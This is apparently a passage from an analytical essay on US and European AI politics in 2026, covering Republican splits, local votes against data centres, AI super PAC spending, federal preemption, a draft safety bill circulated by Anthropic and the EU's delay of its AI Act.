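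The resentment view predicted the bill well, since anger at billionaires strengthened the demand for a strict safety law. But the bill also supports Leicht's warning that popular anger leads to clumsy rules. The best models already match skilled people at many kinds of work, so a court could read the first definition as covering products on sale today. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and it is not yet clear whether any part of it can win a majority in the new one.

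### The right divides

Republicans disagree about whether populism means restraining technology companies or helping them beat China. Josh Hawley's bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, attended a conference on AI in September alongside Sanders. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* that Greg Abbott, then governor of Texas, said data centre companies had dug their own grave.

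On the other side are Trump, Sacks and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose money helped fund the industry's election campaign. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, joined them in calling the warnings overblown. Musk has supported both sides. He backed the call for a slowdown, but he put more than $445 million into Republican campaigns before the midterms, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*.

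The distrust view holds that people who resent the elite will reject federal evaluators along with the companies. Hawley distrusts the companies but wants a stronger federal check on them. Chip Roy's opposition to preemption fits the distrust view better because it keeps power away from Washington, but it also keeps state safety laws in force. Neither man has helped loosen the rules.

These Republicans risked little by disagreeing with Trump, however, because they rarely had to vote on safety. The week many of them rejected his "hoax" line, the House passed a bill about the electricity costs of data centres and then went home until after the election.

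### Data centres on the ballot

That House vote is a clear case of one grievance taking priority over another, and data centres produced more such cases during the year. Data centres house the computers that train and run AI, and they use a great deal of power and water. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on large new ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul chose to act on her own, according to Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. On 14 July she signed an executive order imposing the country's first statewide moratorium on the largest data centres. The order was meant to protect the environment and the power grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). It did not test, inspect or restrict AI models.

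Voters went further in November, deciding 40 of 41 local measures about data centres against the industry, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Ohio held 21 of the votes, and several measures there passed with more than 70% support. Towns such as Conneaut and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and Granville and Urbana banned data centres outright, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Such measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the results exaggerate national opposition. Still, 61% of likely voters nationwide opposed building data centres for AI in a September poll by the New York Times and Siena College.

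The voters complained mostly about local problems. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports anger over utility bills and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. Others worried about water, noise and land. Tax breaks also made some voters resent concentrated gains. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion. An El Paso organiser quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) said rural voters saw the officials closing their schools "also giving billions to data centers". These voters resemble the Milanese drivers, who resented paying for something that mainly benefited other people.

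These votes did little directly for safety rules. A company that can't build in Granville can build elsewhere, and a model trained in another state is as dangerous as one trained in Ohio. If enough states joined New York, the resulting shortage of computing power might slow AI development as a whole, which some safety advocates want. But without testing, slower development would only postpone the danger.

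The indirect effects work in both directions. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Democratic committee chairs will be able to call technology executives to testify, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested that there will be many subpoenas. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates electricity prices for the first time since 1996, and the incoming governor has called for a pause on data centre construction. Ruddock warns that no one can say how many seats data centres decided, because voters were also thinking about the cost of living, corruption and immigration enforcement.

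Safety rules could be drawn into the more partisan fight over data centres. In the New York Times and Siena poll, 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed data centres, a gap of 28 points. The gap over whether safety should come before innovation was seven points in the poll taken that same week. Trump has already tried to merge the two issues by describing one conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers". If voters accept that description, Republicans who want AI tested but also want a data centre's tax revenue may start to see testing as a Democratic cause.

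The view that other grievances take over therefore best predicted the data centre fights. Legislators and voters acted quickly on electricity and land, while Congress put off testing. But anger over data centres has not stopped state legislators from regulating models. New York passed its frontier AI law seven months before the pause, and Illinois enacted its own in the same month as the pause.

### What the industry's campaign money bought

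The largest sums came from *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes such spending as an attempt to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who push them. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

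In this election, AI profits funded both supporters and opponents of safety rules, whereas under the money view they would fund only the opponents. In the June Democratic primary for a New York City congressional seat, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. The primary accounted for nearly 30% of all AI super PAC spending on congressional races. Despite the larger spending on his side, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

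In South Carolina's Senate race, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres a main issue in his Senate campaign, called the incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and won.

These results look like the backlash that the resentment view predicted. In a survey that Landymore describes, three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from an AI super PAC. But an advocacy group that opposes such spending ran the survey, and people rarely know who paid for an advertisement unless an opponent tells them. The election results point to a simpler cause, a national swing to the Democrats, which would hurt Republicans backed by either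 network. Most of those in close races lost, according to Fortune's tally. If voters had been punishing candidates friendly to the industry, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future.

A committee's overall record is also weak evidence of its influence. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite and only 10 of the 18 contested ones. Leading the Future also put most of its $10 million of general election spending into safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. White thinks much of the power of Fairshake and similar committees comes from legislators' fear of them, and that this power has shrunk.

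Fear is also the main way Leading the Future could have influenced policy despite its defeats. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and nobody would know. But the visible evidence suggests that the spending didn't deter legislators. In the three months after Bores's defeat, Illinois enacted its law, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Sanders and Casar proposed their ban. In October Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. This is somewhat encouraging for the industry's opponents, but lobbying on the text of a bill costs less than an election campaign and attracts less attention.

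### Preemption and Anthropic's draft bill

The AI industry has most to gain from quiet lobbying on preemption, a federal ban on state AI laws, but it has so far failed to get one. The Senate voted against a ban in July 2025, and supporters then tried and failed to add one to the yearly defence bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's stayed in force, and New York and Illinois wrote their own.

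So inaction in Congress has blocked binding federal rules, as the money view predicted, but it has also protected the state safety laws.

Anthropic, the company most closely associated with safety, made the next attempt. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act.

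| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | The government licenses them | They certify themselves |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary can suspend it on a written finding | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| State frontier AI laws | Overridden | Overridden, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Self-certification matters because a developer chooses and pays its evaluator. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each evaluator independently has an 80% chance of insisting on reporting it. If the developer can consult five evaluators before hiring one, the chance that at least one would leave the flaw unreported is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

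Concentrated gains would affect the court's decision more directly. The draft would tell the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the youth organisation Encode pointed out that it doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. The more money a model made and the more people depended on it, the stronger the case against blocking it would be. The richest companies would therefore be the hardest to restrain, even if voters wanted them restrained. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for courts to block a model than it is now.

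The draft also set a high bar for government action. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that escape containment, but that the Commerce Department could never write standards for evaluators, so any tightening would need another act of Congress.

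Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language for offices that had asked to see it, and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that nobody should offer such terms even as an opening position. Elsewhere, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic feared rules aimed at itself more than it feared a government unable to regulate everyone. This is plausible, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a security risk.

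This episode fits both the money view and the distrust view. Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose, wrote a weaker bill than the leading one in Congress and showed it to legislators in private, as the money view predicted. The draft also gives a suspicious voter good reason to think that even safety-minded companies write rules to suit themselves, which is how support erodes under the distrust view. But safety advocates, including some who usually praise Anthropic, attacked the draft within days, and the company retreated on at least one clause. A voter following the story would have seen experts opposing the company. Few voters were following it, so the effect on public trust was probably small either way.

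### Europe delays its rules on everyday AI

The European Union gave business more of what it wanted than Congress did. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, and the 16-month postponement for many high-risk uses followed in July 2026. The detailed standards companies needed for compliance were late, which also gave the Commission a technical reason to wait. Without the lobbying, it might have chosen a shorter delay.

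The EU dropped the duties that ordinary workers notice and kept the ones about biological weapons and loss of control. Only the money view predicted this. If other grievances were crowding out safety, we would expect the EU to have kept the duties workers notice and dropped the others.

The nationality of the frontier companies may explain the European pattern better than Olson's argument about small groups, which fits poorly because a handful of frontier companies ought to lobby better than thousands of employers and banks. Most developers of frontier models are American, so European politicians who restrain them put few local jobs, tax payments or pension savings at risk. The duties for high-risk AI systems, however, fall on firms in every member state. In the United States the frontier companies are domestic, and their share prices affect the retirement accounts of millions of voters.
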